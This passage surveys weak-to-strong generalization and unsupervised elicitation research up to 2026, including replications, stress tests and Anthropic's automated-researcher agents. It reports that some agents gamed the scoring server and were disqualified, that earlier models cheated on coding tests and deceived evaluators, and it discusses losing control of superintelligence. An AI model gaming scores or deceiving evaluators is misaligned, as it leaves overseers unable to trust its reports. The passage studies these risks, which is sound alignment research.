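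Burns and colleagues also assumed that people could build a safe automated researcher without first solving hard philosophical questions about human values. A reader objected that the automated researcher would probably have to solve them. That would be very difficult weak-to-strong generalization, and it is unclear how anyone would know whether the answers were right. Another reader replied that the system might not need to solve them if people used it only for uncontroversial goals, such as extending life or making money. The reply doesn't fully fit OpenAI's plan, in which the system's main job was to work out how to align its successors. That job may well raise questions about what people should want from those successors.

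Another critic thought OpenAI's plan was close to circular. Aligning superhuman systems takes a lot of difficult intellectual work, the critic argued, and a system able to do that work quickly would already be superhuman. Developers would therefore have to align it first, without its help. The critic had expected weaker-than-human systems to be able to supervise one another, and so thought such results gave little evidence about supervising a superhuman one. The plan depends on a middle stage in which a model is capable enough to help with alignment research but close enough to human level for people to align it. Burns and colleagues assumed that this stage would exist and last long enough to be useful.

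## Replications, unsupervised elicitation and automated researchers, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's Superalignment team came to an end in May 2024, and Leike and Burns continued this line of research at Anthropic.

Other groups repeated the 2023 experiment on models that anyone can download. EleutherAI used Qwen1.5 0.5B, an Alibaba model, as the weak supervisor for Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with eight billion parameters, about 16 times as many. On four of 25 language datasets, every model scored almost perfectly, which left no gap to recover. PGR was above zero on the other 21. OpenAI had used supervisors and students from a single family of models, and this result shows that weak-to-strong generalization can also occur between families.

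These runs already included a version of the 2023 confidence loss. It did better than naive finetuning on 16 of the 21 datasets, though the difference could be due to chance. No other method helped consistently. In one, the trained student relabelled its own training data, and a fresh copy of the student was trained on the new labels. In others, EleutherAI fitted simple classifiers to the student's activations and used them to replace the weak labels or discard the most doubtful ones. These classifier methods generally made results worse.

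EleutherAI suggested that naive finetuning may already draw out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. It also warned that after many rounds of relabelling, a student might settle on whichever distinction it picks up most readily, even if that distinction has nothing to do with the task.

### Labels from the model itself

If labels only have to bring out what a model already knows, the model might be able to supply them itself. Wen, Ankner and colleagues, including Burns and Leike, tested this idea in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025). They describe the approach as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization in which developers ignore the weak human supervision altogether.

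Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for the set of labels with the highest score:

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

To measure mutual predictability, the method gives the pretrained model every example but one, along with their labels, and records the probability the model assigns to the label of the remaining example. It repeats this for each example and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities. The total is high when the labels follow a single concept that the model recognizes. For example, if "honesty is more harmless than lying" has the label "true", the model can predict the same label for "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests".

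Giving every example the same label would also make the labels easy to predict. The second term prevents this by penalizing contradictions, such as marking two different answers to one maths problem as correct. The number α sets the balance between the two terms.

Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the search builds one up gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
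2. It picks another example and gives it the label the model finds most likely, given the labels so far.
3. It resolves any contradictions by choosing the consistent labels with the best score.
4. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it keeps the change only some of the time, and less often as the search goes on.

The researchers then finetuned the model on the labels it had produced. When judging solutions to school maths problems, Llama 3 8B reached 77.0% accuracy, compared with 78.1% after training on correct labels. On a test of common misconceptions, Llama 3 70B reached 90.9%, compared with 92.0% after training on correct labels. When the task was to choose the more helpful and harmless of two replies, training on the model's own labels gave 68.0% accuracy, compared with 65.5% for training on labels from human raters.

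The "correct" answers in that last test were majority votes among four people, so the result does not show judgment beyond human level. To test for that, the researchers used a task on which models already outperform people. The model saw two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to pick the man's. Five human annotators were right about 60% of the time. The model was right about 80% of the time with either ICM's labels or correct ones.

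Unlike the 2023 experiment, this one went on to train an assistant, using Claude Sonnet 4, one of Anthropic's commercial models. The researchers trained one reward model on 5,000 comparisons labelled by the pretrained model and another on Anthropic's human labels, then used each to train an assistant. The two assistants scored about the same on average, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding. These scores came from a third reward model, so they include whatever errors that model makes. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a June 2025 post by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, reported that an earlier assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku had outperformed its human-supervised counterpart.

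The method fails when the concept people want is not salient to the model. The researchers built pairs of poems in which the preferred poem always contained the word "sun", and told the model only to judge which was better. It did no better than chance, because its judgments of poem quality did not depend on that word. Even labels from an unreliable supervisor could have given it some evidence of the intended preference. A method that discards such labels depends on the model's most coherent reading of the task being the one people intended.

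*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation of why the method can work so well. It treats coherence as favoring simple explanations, with the pretrained model defining what counts as simple. Favoring simple explanations guards against overfitting when correct labels are scarce, but it cannot help with a preference like the one for sun poems, which nothing in pretraining makes simple.

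### Stress tests in 2026

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (January 2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found that much simpler methods do nearly as well on the same datasets. One of them repeatedly prompts the model with its own earlier answers and removes contradictions between rounds. Finetuning this way closed 91% to 99% of the gap between the untrained model and one finetuned on correct labels. For prompting, just adding examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap. The researchers concluded that closing most of the gap on these datasets "is not a very high bar."

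The comparison also depended on the amount of data. With about 2,000 examples, the low-compute unsupervised methods nearly matched training on correct labels. With about 30,000, training on correct labels gained roughly ten percentage points, while these methods gained less or collapsed to near chance. The researchers think larger training runs teach the model something new, which elicitation cannot do. They did not test ICM with the larger dataset.

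They also found problems with the original results. When they ran the published code on the helpfulness comparisons, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had covered 256 examples. The code also failed to reproduce the reported result on the blog posts, where the model already scored about 75% with no examples, leaving little to elicit. On the misconceptions test, the original consistency rule used the correct answers to decide which statements had to share a label, so some information about the answers may have leaked into a method that was supposed to use none.

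A month later, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) made the datasets harder in ways they expect real tasks to be hard, in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They tested one of the methods above, several others that need no labels, and training on easy questions only, but not ICM or weak-to-strong training.

First, they added features that might be more salient than the truth. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one solution to a maths problem, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. When the task was to judge whether public statements were true, nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth.

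Next, they trained on computer commands that were almost all safe and tested whether the methods could pick out malicious ones. No method that learned from those commands scored above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Training on easy questions reached 0.87 with the larger of two models. Finally, they mixed maths problems with political opinions that have no correct answer, and the methods were about as confident on the opinions as on the maths. Combining methods helped only partly.

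These failures resemble the human simulator problem. If a widespread human error is more salient to a model than the truth, its most coherent labels may follow the error. Canavan and colleagues warn that such a failure could go unnoticed, because people would use these methods where they have no correct labels to compare against.

Other researchers kept the weak supervisor and tried to make better use of its labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a neural network to predict, from the supervisor's internal activations, which of its labels are correct. Students trained using these predictions came close to the strong ceiling in several domains. The method would be hard to apply to human supervisors, because developers cannot read a person's activations.

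Rahman, Shen and colleagues, including Izmailov, a lead author on the 2023 experiment, studied models that reason step by step. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), they ran reinforcement learning with very few problems, with wrong rewards, or with rewards that used no correct answers. A small Llama model did not generalize in any of the three cases. It succeeded after the researchers gave it more pretraining on relevant text and finetuned it on worked examples of reasoning. This fits Yao and colleagues' findings on pretraining.

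### Automated researchers

AI agents can also use PGR as a score to improve. Leike made this point in January 2026 in the post *Alignment is not solved*, and in April Anthropic published a study that had agents do this, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. The study used the task of predicting which of two chat replies people prefer, the kind of task on which OpenAI's student models had done worst. Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat supervised Qwen3-4B-Base, which has eight times as many parameters.

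Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, including naive finetuning and a form of unsupervised elicitation, and reached a best PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, or 800 hours across all the agents, and their best method reached a PGR of 0.97. Each agent had its own workspace, could share findings and code with the others, and could send predictions to a server that returned a PGR. The whole effort cost about $18,000.

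The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction to explore. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and reached a little under three times the human result. Prescribing a fixed workflow also made them less effective.

Several of the agents' methods relied heavily on the student's judgment, as the confidence loss had. One, which scored 0.78, estimated how likely the supervisor was to be wrong on each example, then combined the weak label with the student's initial preference into a better label. Another, which scored 0.93, gave more weight to examples where the weak label agreed with a pattern in the student's activations. It then adjusted the student to give the same verdict whichever order the two replies came in.

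In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers next tried two of the best methods on other tasks. They could adjust the settings but not the methods themselves. The top method reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking maths and 0.47 on checking code, about twice the best human-tuned result for code. The second reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse at code. It relied on the student's answers before training, which were much weaker for code.

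A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems, produced a gain of only 0.5 percentage points, too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic calls the method in this trial the agents' most effective, but according to the full report, it was the one that had scored 0.78. The researchers suspect they elicited the model's initial preferences poorly, since they tried only one simple way of asking for them.

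Some agents gamed the scoring, and the researchers disqualified the entries they caught.

A PGR of 0.97 shows that the earlier methods had left much of the student's ability on this dataset unused. This is evidence against extending EleutherAI's suggestion about naive finetuning to tasks like this one.

However, the agents had more than weak labels to work with, because they could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that scored each attempt against the correct answers. Nobody could run such a server for a task that no person can judge. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the repeated scoring in effect turned the test set into a tuning set, so 0.97 probably overstates how well the best method would do on new data. The results on maths and code are better evidence, and they vary much more.

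The "correct" answers were also preference labels, so PGR does not measure whether the student is honest or would follow people's intentions elsewhere. Anthropic says the study is not a sign that its models are general-purpose alignment scientists, because it deliberately chose a problem with one objective measure of success. It hopes a method that works across many domains could eventually train agents to judge research that is harder to grade.

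The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) doubts that people could rely on this kind of automated research. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that training against human reviewers leaves mainly the mistakes reviewers are least likely to catch. Agents that share weights and training data are also likely to make the same mistakes, so agreement among them would be weak evidence that they are right.

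### Leike, Hubinger and Christiano on what remains unsolved

In his January 2026 post, Leike called himself more optimistic about alignment than ever. He had been nervous earlier in 2025, when models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning cheated on coding tests and deceived people in evaluations. By the end of the year, newer models misbehaved much less in automated audits, where one AI system tries to provoke bad behaviour in another and a third judges the result. Fairly simple additions to the training data made a large difference. This supports his 2022 view that training can get a model to act on what it knows about people's wishes, at least while people can still check its behaviour.

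Leike limited the claim in the same way, writing that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because they could read and understand what models produced. They had not yet solved the problem of supervising models whose work people cannot follow. His team had spent much of 2025 on difficult tasks without clear grading criteria and had made little progress. His goal was still a human-level automated researcher, whose work experts could check.

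His premise that models "aren't really superhuman yet" dates from earlier in 2026, before AI models proved mathematical results that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. A proof checker, a program that tests every step of a formal proof, verified those results. The checker does not make the mistakes a weak supervisor makes, and it does not need to understand how anyone found the proof. The results therefore show that models can surpass people where reliable checking exists, but they do not test weak supervision.

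In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who also works at Anthropic, put more weight on what remains untested. He considered current models fairly well aligned but wrote that researchers had not really encountered the problem of overseeing systems smarter than themselves. He said some records of a model's work were long enough that AI help was useful for reading them, but humans could still understand all of them. He called for oversight methods that work when correct answers are unavailable, and for better predictions of how training generalizes.

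The 2023 experiment relied on the assumption that a pretrained model will not be deceptive before finetuning, which Hubinger's view of pretraining partly supports. He put the chance that pretraining alone leads to catastrophic misalignment at 1% to 5%, down from 5% to 10% two years earlier. He worried more about extensive reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world, which could reward a model for gaining resources and power. He favoured automating alignment research, but thought aligning the automated researcher might require solving some of the hard problems.

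In an August 2026 debate that gustaf (2026) published in *Transcript*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of such plans, said that today's institutions probably could not align superintelligence. Geoffrey Irving, who works on scalable oversight, strongly disagreed.

Christiano, who described the human simulator problem in 2021, later became more worried about timing. In September 2026, he cited the "continued difficulty of alignment" in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* and wrote that he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it without more robust alignment (Christiano, 2026). In November, Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarized Christiano's view that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. According to Patel's summary, better grading and fixes for models that game their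 rewards should help for the next few generations, and after that the hope is that AI systems will work out the solution themselves while their abilities are rapidly increasing.
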